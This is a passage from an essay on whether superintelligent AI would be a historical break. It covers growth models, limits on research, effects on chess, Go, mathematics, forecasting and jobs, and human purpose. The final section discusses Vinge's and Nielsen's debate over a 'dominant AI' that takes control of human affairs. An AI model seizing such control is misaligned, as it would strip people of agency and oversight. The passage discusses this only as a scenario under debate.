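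Harm may also come faster than benefit. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that weak links slow the gains from AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can ruin the whole chain. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do damage without waiting for the rest of the economy to catch up.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most detailed case that greater intelligence would change the material world quickly. They expect AI to drive a "technology explosion", a large and lasting rise in the rate of technological progress. They think it more likely than not that the world would then see a century's worth of progress in a decade.

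They start with the supply of researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When they wrote in 2025, the computing power needed to run an AI system of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run such systems was growing two and a half times a year. Together these trends allow 25 times as many artificial researchers each year. Once machines contribute as much research as people do, total research effort would begin to grow hundreds of times faster than before.

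More researchers don't bring proportionally more progress. To account for this, the model uses αS^λ A^(−β) as the growth rate of technology, where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ is 0.75 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so a hundredfold increase in research effort speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. The exponent β is 2.4 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

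For progress to become ten times as fast immediately, research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10. To keep up that pace as problems got harder, effort would then have to grow by 40% a year. The total increase over ten years would be about 620-fold, averaging out to roughly a doubling every year. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year after machines match people, which would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress in a decade.

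So far the model treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments and equipment would slow it down, but they don't expect this to rule out a century of progress in a decade. Average progress could still be high if mathematics and computer science advanced quickly while particle physics stood still. If experiments were scarce, AI could spend millions of years' worth of thought choosing the best ones and learning as much as possible from the data. Firms would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories. To allow for these constraints, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds a thousand times over.

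This result depends heavily on the chosen elasticity of substitution between thought and equipment. The version of the model that includes physical resources combines the two as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is cognitive work and P is physical work and equipment. This formula has an elasticity of exactly 1, so enough extra thought can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. For progress to be ten times as fast with no new equipment, cognitive work would have to rise about 80-fold at the start instead of 21.5-fold, which is a small obstacle when it grows fivefold a year.

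With the same weights but an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite thought would multiply effective research effort by at most 3.3 and make progress at most about 2.5 times as fast. To reach the 620-fold increase, physical research capacity would then have to grow at least 186-fold in ten years, or about 69% a year. Ordinary builders don't put up laboratories that fast, so robots would have to build them, and an explosion in industry would have to come before the explosion in technology rather than result from it.

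Nobody knows which elasticity is right for research done mostly by machines. An elasticity of 1 can't hold without limit, since no amount of thought would let someone test every drug in a single test tube. But 0.5 may be too pessimistic for fields where simulations can replace many experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that if extra researchers find less and less to do in parallel, a ten-million-fold increase in effort would speed up progress only about thirteenfold, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They say the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

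The kind of break would also depend on which fields sped up, which an average across fields doesn't show. A century of mathematics in a decade, with ordinary progress in medicine, would leave people ageing and dying much as they do now, though it might strain their ability to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events since 1925 happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, about two hundred days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would still think at their usual pace, so they would have a tenth of the time to decide how to respond to each event.

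### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reached a similar estimate for biology by asking what other factors limit what intelligence can achieve. He has an obvious interest in the value of powerful AI, but his argument gives considerable weight to its limits. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He asks how much a little more intelligence would help with each task, just as an air force short of planes might ask how much another pilot would help.

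He names five things that can run short when intelligence is plentiful:

- Speed of the outside world: cells, animals and machinery take their own time.
- Data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Predictability: nobody can forecast a chaotic system very far ahead.
- Human consent and law: trials need approval, and people change their habits slowly.
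- Physical laws: nothing can go faster than light.

Amodei expects these limits to be severe at first, but he expects intelligent machines to get around many of them later, though not the laws of physics. A machine can't speed up an experiment on mice, but it might develop a test on cells that makes the mice unnecessary. It could also help build a larger particle accelerator to collect data that existing ones haven't.

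He forecasts that such systems would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that many of them could have been made sooner. For example, researchers had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR, a method of editing genes, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it this way. He thinks that much of the time biology seemed to spend waiting, as in the ten-year project, was really time researchers took to think.

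He doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and equipment takes time to build. Clinical trials worry him less than one might expect. They often take years because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit, but regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months.

Ageing is a harder case, and it matters most for the human condition. Amodei thinks people might live to 150 because of this compressed century. Testing directly whether a treatment has that effect would take most of a century. He therefore suggests that the most important missing piece may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, with which researchers could tell within months whether a treatment was working. If no such marker exists, even a superintelligence might not find a quick way round this wait.

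The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections and existing laws and institutions will constrain it more. A critic in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, makes the opposite objection, that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is true, but it doesn't show that they can be avoided, or avoided quickly.

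### Factories that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse's second explosion is industrial. Until now, firms that bought more machines eventually ran short of people to work with them. If robots could do nearly all skilled manual work, they could mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots and build the next factory. Industry could then double repeatedly without needing more human workers.

A new high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, though Tesla finished one in Shanghai in ten months. As a rough estimate, if a set of automated factories could reproduce itself in two years, and three-quarters of them worked on doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. Robots could pay for themselves sooner. A robot that costs $100,000 and works five times as many hours as a person earning $50,000 a year would do $250,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $25,000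 a year to run, it would earn back its price in under six months.

That wage would fall as robots multiplied, and so would the return on the next robot. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the calculation only to the early stage, before the market fills up. They say that growth could be very fast at its peak, perhaps with doublings in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their combined weight in less than a week. Fruit flies show that physics allows complicated machinery to copy itself quickly, but they don't need semiconductor plants, and they can eat fruit that other organisms have grown.

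Resources would leave room for a lot of growth. Humanity uses about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, so solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as we use today. Prices should also fall as manufacturers gain experience. The cost of solar panels has dropped by about 20% with every doubling of the total installed. If humanoid robots followed the same trend, making 100,000 times as many would cut their price by more than 97%.

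The start would be slower, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. If the early doublings took two or three years, industry would be roughly ten times its original size after about eight years, and most people would notice only towards the end. Growth this fast would easily pass the pace test, since the world economy now takes more than twenty years to double.

An explosion in physical production might still raise measured GDP only modestly. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to farming, which now makes up less than 1% of the American economy because it became so productive. If manufacturing's share shrank for the same reason, people could have vastly more goods, while measured growth would depend on whatever remained scarce. Their forecast is therefore closer to Jones and Tonetti's than it appears from the headline numbers.

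### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of an explosion. They argue that AI will have large effects but will spread through society as electricity and the internet did. "Normal" is a slightly misleading word, because they don't mean small or predictable.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes an argument that human labour would not be superfluous even with "superintelligent" AI. The argument rests on a distinction between capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. For example, a machine might design an excellent air traffic control system but have no power to install it. The United States still runs air traffic control on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the consequences of delay are well known and the obstacle is not the lack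 of a better design.

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the path from invention to effect into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model, and companies turn it into products. Early users then learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations adapt and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit. A better model shortens the first stage and perhaps the second, but the last stage often requires many people to agree.

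In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor extend this to machines that improve themselves. They say that many limits on the power of AI "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a machine can't remove them by improving its own design. As the words in brackets show, they are partly predicting that institutions will slow AI down and partly recommending it. If those limits hold only because people choose to keep them, superintelligence would not be enough by itself to bring about a breakpoint, but the limits would weaken if people chose differently.

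*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive slowly at first, that doesn't show that they will stay slow or that AI resembles earlier inventions. This seems right, because a machine that can plan a company's reorganisation, train its staff and write its software does some of the adapting that electric motors left to people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also aim to explain less than their critics sometimes suppose. They think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they don't try to describe what would come after the world they expect. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. So assuming for the sake of argument that a superintelligence has arrived means setting aside part of their theory, but their distinction between capability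 and power still applies.

They made one checkable prediction, that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from the summer of 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie, although the people had been well ahead in the spring of 2025. The prediction had not failed, but the trend was against it. Their economic argument would hold even if the prediction failed, because a government can ignore an excellent forecast.

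### What had changed by the end of 2026

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, and the American economy looked healthy but not unusual. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The estimate was revised upward partly because of investment in AI. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not the machines inside ever make anyone else more productive. Output per hour worked is a better measure of that productivity effect. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it 2.1% above its level a year earlier, at the low end of the range of annual growth over the previous two years.

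These figures can't rule out much, because they cover an economy in which many firms had only begun to use AI agents, and they miss benefits that people get for free. But they do show that very capable machines could exist for a while without a visible break in the growth of output.

Software is a better place to look, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, so that the comparison group would not include people whose AI use was unrecorded.

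They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines of code, interactive agents write code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents take a whole assignment and work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What the developers produced | Change after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | +180% |
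| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Releases (finished versions) | +30% |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

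The gain shrank further once the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces. The number of new applications rose in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any. A growing share had almost no users. The additional programs may have been poor, or people may need time to discover good ones, but the data don't show which. The data also exclude the software that companies write for themselves, where some of the most valuable gains may be.

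### Would the same limits hold back a superintelligence?

A study of today's programmers can measure how much they are held back by the work that AI doesn't yet do well, but not whether that work will always need people. Programmers review AI-written code, for example, because AI makes mistakes, and a superintelligence would make fewer and find them faster. Results from three generations of tools already suggest that the constraint can loosen, since autocomplete alone raised releases by 10% and the full set raised them by 30%. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to depend on whether future tools need less review or take over more of the later steps, and they warn that their numbers may not apply outside software.

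The result for users is more likely to hold for a superintelligence, because people would still have a limited number of hours to try the programs it wrote. Patients' bodies would still need time to respond to a drug, and officials with a legal right to refuse could still do so. Evidence from weaker systems is therefore a reasonable guide to bottlenecks caused by the physical world or other people's choices, but a poor guide to those caused by the limits of human thought.

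Expert opinion is some evidence that there could be a long delay between machines being able to do a job and being used to do it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which they say also requires deployment, was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally. Changing the wording of a question about a single milestone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, and it isn't clear why machines that were better than people at everything would need two generations to take over the work. The respondents may have expected slow adoption, or may not have compared their two answers.

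A superintelligence could probably remove intellectual bottlenecks within months, and those caused by missing machinery over years or a few decades, if people let it build.

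## What becomes of human intelligence when machines surpass it?

If a superintelligence removed the bottlenecks of slow human thinking, the people who used to do that thinking would have less to do. Writers who worry about this often say that machines will displace human intelligence, which can mean at least three different losses. People may no longer be the best at something, as no sprinter is as fast as a car. They may no longer be needed, because machines do the work just as well without them. Or they may no longer bother to do it, so that both the activity and the skill die out.

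When machines surpass people at something, people don't always stop doing it or watching others do it. Cars are faster than sprinters, but stadiums still fill up for the hundred metres. People still bake bread at home in towns with a good bakery, though they don't need to. But few adults do long division by hand now that every phone has a calculator. Machines already match or surpass people in several fields, so we can look at what people in those fields kept doing.

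### Games after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster. People remained useful for a while after they stopped being the best. From 1998 Kasparov promoted chess played by teams of a person and a computer, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were good at judging which program to trust in which position. That skill lost its value as the programs improved. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computers, almost every top-level game now ends in a draw.

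Chess is more popular than it was in 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Millions of people watch Magnus Carlsen, although a program on a phone would beat him, and they consider it cheating when a player secretly consults a program. Chess moves have no use outside the game, so programs that find better moves don't replace human players for spectators, who want to see what a person can do.

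Go offers better measurements, because professionals have recorded their games for decades and the machine's arrival can be dated to March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. In every position, KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human one. A human move as good as KataGo's scored 100, and one that left the chance of winning three percentage points lower than KataGo's move did scored 97.

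The scores barely rose for 66 years, then climbed sharply after 2016. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. The study covers the first sixty moves of each game, and each player makes thirty of them. Someone who played each of those thirty moves 0.6 points better would gain roughly 18 points of winning chance against an opponent who hadn't improved.

After AlphaGo, players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and the first new move they played improved by about 1.1 points. That move had been 0.6 points worse than a familiar one on average, but afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse.

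Memorising the machine's moves doesn't seem to explain the players' improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, although memory is little help there because 99% of games have left every sequence on record by move 21. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the machine's line improved too. This doesn't prove that AlphaGo caused the change, but it is hard to think of anything else that could have ended 66 years of little improvement at that moment. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), points out that only a superhuman program can take such measurements, since a program no better than people couldn't detect their improvement.

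So losing to machines seems to have made professional Go players better at Go, though not all of them found this comforting. After his defeat, Lee said AlphaGo had made him realise he must study the game more. But he retired in 2019, explaining that even the top human player now faced an opponent nobody could beat.

### What mathematicians are still for

Mathematics is a harder case than chess, because a proof is useful to people who don't care how anyone found it. As late as February 2026, Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no language model come up with a genuinely new idea. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted him without disagreeing, but warned that the state of the art could change quickly.

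Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share had risen from 4% in April. Only 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, though some authors may not have disclosed such help. In October, Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models could produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human intervention.

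Then in November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers. The work took about six weeks. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) describes the result as some 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. Members of the Lean community independently checked the proof, and it passed. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would settle the question together around 2050.

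People do not yet understand how the proof works. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and would probably still not understand it.

If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, anyone who only wanted to know whether it was true would have the answer. Most mathematicians also want to know why it is true, and they would still have to learn that themselves, though a machine may turn out to be the best teacher.

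Some of this learning has already begun with another famous problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even roughly right answers to certain puzzles. After OpenAI released a proof, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied it closely with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who first proposed the conjecture. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson said she probably understood the proof as well as anyone does. She gave two whiteboard talks on it, and he and others encouraged her to give them again in Texas.

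STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to show this kind of understanding. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. For the 2027 conference, every author must be human, nobody may be an author on more than five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains it for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI for the research and the slides, but a person has to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so in principle a correct proof of a famous conjecture could be rejected because none of its authors could explain it.

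The organisers call these rules experiments. They had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, but STOC received 1,665 despite the limit. A video can show only that an author understands the finished result, which the author may have recently learned from the machine. That may be enough for a conference held partly so that people can learn from one another.

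In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) argues that mathematics is by definition a human practice. He says that colleagues who care only about truth should fund whatever produces the most of it. By his definition, machines can't displace mathematicians, but a university that wants theorems can accept the definition and still hire fewer people. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* separates the threat to careers from the threat to what mathematicians do. Either could happen without the other. Universities might keep all their professors but let them publish proofs that nobody understands, or they might cut half the posts while the remaining mathematicians understand more than ever.

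Etingof and Gerovitch want the mathematics profession to stop rewarding whoever proves a theorem first, and to hire people for their understanding, judgement and ability to explain, as shown in talks and oral examinations. This would suit good teachers better than people who became mathematicians to settle open questions.

Many young mathematicians seem to be of that kind. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, researchers at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). Romero (2026) reports the results in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

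| Question | Unfavourable answers | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a permanent post | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 said "very unhappy" and 6 said "very happy".

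The survey began as a small questionnaire within one department and spread from there, so the respondents were not a random sample, and the most upset may have been the most likely to reply. They also reported a change in their chances of staying, not that they had left. On the other hand, almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. About 17% of respondents were paying $200 a month for the best version of ChatGPT, which DeepTech attributes mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

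Established mathematicians have more reason to be cheerful about AI than students do. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career", and has used it to prove new theorems. But students who hoped to earn a post by proving theorems now have to compete with the same tool that assists professors who already have one. If enough students leave, the field could run out of mathematicians within a generation, even if no professor is dismissed.

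### Predicting elections and hurricanes

Machines have only matched people at forecasting, as the tie between professionals and bots on Metaculus in the summer of 2026 showed. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, also ranked participants individually, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. But people took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In September, bots took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

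A machine that is nearly as good as people and much cheaper is often enough to make them unnecessary. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that hiring a team of top forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster who works with a company that builds forecasting bots, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. A government department that wants two hundred forecasts within days will get them from a machine, even if a few people in the world could do slightly better.

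The work left for people mostly comes before or after the forecast itself. De Neufville thinks the main difficulty may now be how to use accurate forecasts, since a probability alone is little help to someone making a decision. A minister needs to know why a famine is likely and what would make it less likely. Alexander says nobody yet knows how well AI answers questions of this type, such as how one event would change the chances of another. People also still supervise the bots, and de Neufville wonders how much longer that will be necessary. Chess players had a similar role for a few years after 1997.

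Hurricane forecasters have kept the final say even where a machine predicts better than they do. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry found that by early September the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the centre's official forecasts had, by up to 30% at five days. It only matched the official forecasts on storm strength. The centre ranks the model among its best tools, so its forecasters presumably saw the model's predictions, and on average they seem to have done worse by departing from its predicted paths.

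People still issue the official forecast, partly for accuracy and partly because someone has to be accountable for it. County officials who evacuate hospitals because of a warning will want somebody who can explain it and answer for it if the storm turns away. They would want this even if the model were right more often than any person. But explaining and answering for forecasts requires fewer people, and perhaps different ones.

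### A hobby that ended

Chess players carried on after losing to machines, but not every hobby survives AI, even though hobbyists aren't working for the money. Users of the site decomp.dev reconstructed the source code of finished video games, which could take a team of volunteers years. By October 2026 some hobbyists were using AI to do this work. On 15 October the site announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the hobby, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). The work suits AI agents because they can automatically compare their result with the original game, TechSpot explains in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026).

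The difference from chess is probably due to what the volunteers wanted. They enjoyed solving the puzzles, but they also enjoyed making something that did not yet exist. People can always start a new chess game, but a video game needs reconstructing only once. A chess club can also protect its games by banning computers, but if a team of volunteers bans them, a stranger with an AI agent can still finish reconstructing the same game first, and then the team's work has no use. One site's closure doesn't show that everyone has stopped.

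This is a bad sign for mathematics, because an open problem also needs solving only once. It is a somewhat better sign for the parts of mathematics that every generation has to repeat, such as learning and explaining it.

### Paid work by the end of 2026

Employers usually buy work for its results, so paid work is much closer to reconstructing games than to playing chess. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of the next models in its table.

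A rise from one project in forty to two in five within about a year is very fast. But the score doesn't mean that machines could take over 41.3% of freelance work, still less of all work. A client who doesn't know in advance which two of five projects will turn out well has to pay somebody to check all five. The index covers remote projects with a written brief and a finished product, so it leaves out most of what a nurse, a plumber or a manager does. It also measures what agents can do, so it can rise without anyone losing a job.

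The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

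AI can't be the whole explanation. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could not carry out a project by itself, so something else must have started the decline. Interest rates had risen steeply, and many firms had hired too many office workers during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the years used to draw the trend. Still, we would expect hiring to fall if AI were replacing beginners' work first. The pattern resembles what the young mathematicians fear, in that people who already have jobs keep them while newcomers can't get in. Some students have already responded by avoiding computing degrees.

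### Would there always be something left to do?

Economists have an old reason to think that people could find work even if machines did everything better. In 1817 David Ricardo used the idea now called comparative advantage to explain why a country gains from trade even if its partner needs less labour to produce every good. Someone who is worse at every task is usually only slightly worse at some of them, relative to the others, and the better worker gains by handing those tasks to that person.

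Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms, while a person can write one report or clean one room. In the time it takes to clean a room, the machine could write ten reports, but the person could write only one. So the machine should write reports and the person should clean rooms, even though the machine is ten times as fast at cleaning.

How much the person earns depends on how scarce the machines are. If there are few of them and each report sells for $5, an hour of machine time is worth $500, and having a machine clean a room costs $50. The person can charge up to $50 an hour for cleaning, and may be richer than before the machines came. If firms build so many machines that an hour of machine time costs only $10, a machine can clean a room for $1. The person still has the same comparative advantage in cleaning, but nobody will pay them more than $1 an hour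 to clean.

Comparative advantage therefore ensures that people have something to sell, but not that they will earn enough to live on. It protects wages while machines are scarce, for example because there aren't enough chips or power stations, or while people can do some tasks that machines can't do at all. The robots that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, which could mine ore and build more robots, would end both conditions.

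Even a very low wage might not get someone hired. An employer has to explain the work, check it and correct the mistakes, and if this costs more than the work is worth, the employer would lose money at any wage. People also need land and energy to live, and machines would compete for both. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1920 but only about 3 million horses by 1960, because a horse's work no longer paid for its feed, even though it could pull a cart as well as ever.

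Unlike horses, people can own the machines or vote themselves a share of what the machines produce, and either could support them without wages. Some people would also keep their jobs because their customers are paying for a person. Altman, in the 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writes that people have a "curious advantage" over AI because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. Chess supports his point, since people still watch human players, but very few of the hundreds of millions who know the rules make a living from playing. Nursing and teaching might be better guides to how many jobs would remain, because a patient or a pupil takes up much more of somebody's time than a spectator does.

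### Families, games and lakes

Whether life would change in the way that matters for a breakpoint is still an open question. Altman expects that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different", because people will go on loving their families, making art, playing games and swimming in lakes. But he also expects the decade to be wildly different in other important ways, including the loss of whole classes of jobs. He thinks people get used to almost anything, so each wonder soon becomes routine. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have fake jobs, because they have plenty of food and seem to be playing games to amuse themselves. Altman hopes that jobs a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and is sure they will feel important to the people doing them.

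As the head of OpenAI, he has an interest in making this future sound gentle, but his list is hard to dispute, since people don't need to be the most intelligent beings on Earth to enjoy such things. However, if we judged by the same list, we would miss every earlier break too. Foragers loved their families, played games and swam in lakes, and so did the farmers and factory workers who came after them. By this standard, neither farming nor industry changed life in the most important ways, and a test that doesn't count farming as a break is too strict to be very useful. The farmer's view of modern jobs tends to support the other side, since he would think that the terms of life had changed completely.

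The need to work is one of the basic facts covered by the test of the human condition, and it has shaped most of the others. It largely determines where people live, when they get up, what they learn as children and how they describe themselves to strangers. If it disappeared for nearly everyone within a few decades, the change would be bigger than most of those historians name periods after, even if people still aged and died.

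In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to define superintelligence, considers what people would live for if everything went well. He imagines a world where machines can do all the work, nobody is poor or oppressed, and technology has solved every problem it can. He distinguishes two ways in which people would become redundant. In shallow redundancy, nobody needs to work for a living, but people still have to exercise to stay healthy, study to learn and look after their own children. In deep redundancy, those reasons to act disappear too. A pill keeps people as fit as exercise would, so anyone who still runs does it for the sake of running. A machine can put knowledge straight into people's brains, and a robot can bring up a child better than they can.

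Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good. People would still have pleasure, beauty, friendship and activities they enjoy for their own sake. Purpose is the hardest thing to preserve, and here he relies partly on artificial purposes, like those that games provide. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but that wouldn't be golf, and no machine can play the round for her. Other purposes would come from what people want of one another. For example, a child who wants his father at the school play would not accept a substitute, even a better one.

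Chess and Go are good evidence that artificial purposes can last, and can even get people to improve. The young mathematicians and the volunteers of decomp.dev are evidence that people don't easily replace a real purpose with an artificial one. Nearly all of them had chosen their puzzles for pleasure, and many lost enthusiasm once a machine could solve them. The mathematicians were also worried about their careers, so we can't tell how many would have stayed enthusiastic with a secure income. A few do seem willing to treat mathematics as golfers treat golf. Chu (2026), in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, mentions colleagues, known as "AI vegans", who refuse to use the machines.

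How people fare when nobody needs them seems to depend heavily on how they came to be in that position. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. The villagers had plenty of time to read, yet they borrowed only about half as many library books as two years earlier. They had lost their wages and standing along with their work. Retired people with a decent pension also have no job, but many of them keep busy reading, gardening and singing in choirs. A world in which machines did the thinking could resemble either Marienthal or a comfortable retirement. The 'retirement' outcome would be better, but it would require nearly everyone to retire at about twenty, which no society has tried.

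## Would people lose control of their own affairs?

Agency is the power of people, singly or together, to decide and to make their decisions count. Retired people have mostly stopped working, but they still decide where to live, how to vote and when to change doctors. A patient with no medical training can refuse an operation that three surgeons recommend, and the surgeons have to accept it. Because agency is separate from intelligence, people might keep it even after machines surpassed them at everything. They might also lose it to machines that were still worse than them at some things.

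### Dominant machines and limited ones

In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". This could mean that people die out, that they stop being the most intelligent beings on Earth, or that they lose control of their own affairs. Only the second follows by definition from the arrival of superintelligence.

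The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned the third in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay. He used "dominant AI" for a machine that takes control of every area where people care about being in charge. A limited AI may be just as intelligent, but it occupies some niche that people don't seriously use, so human life elsewhere goes on much as before. Nielsen thought dominant AI was far from certain, because very intelligent beings may not want to run everyone else's affairs or be able to, and he gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president.

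Nielsen's other comparison, which he admitted was extreme, was with bacteria. People and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what dominance means, and their interests mostly don't overlap. People use some microbes, such as the mould that produces penicillin, though he added that one could equally say the mould uses people.

This comparison led Vinge to concede that people and superhuman beings might share the same territory. He added that people might mistake such a being for another force of nature rather than recognise it as intelligent. His one worry was that second- and third-rate superhuman beings might stay behind even if the greatest ones preferred to live elsewhere. This is a better reply than it looks, because people would keep control only if every machine capable of taking over were a limited AI, and a single dominant one would be enough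 to end that control.

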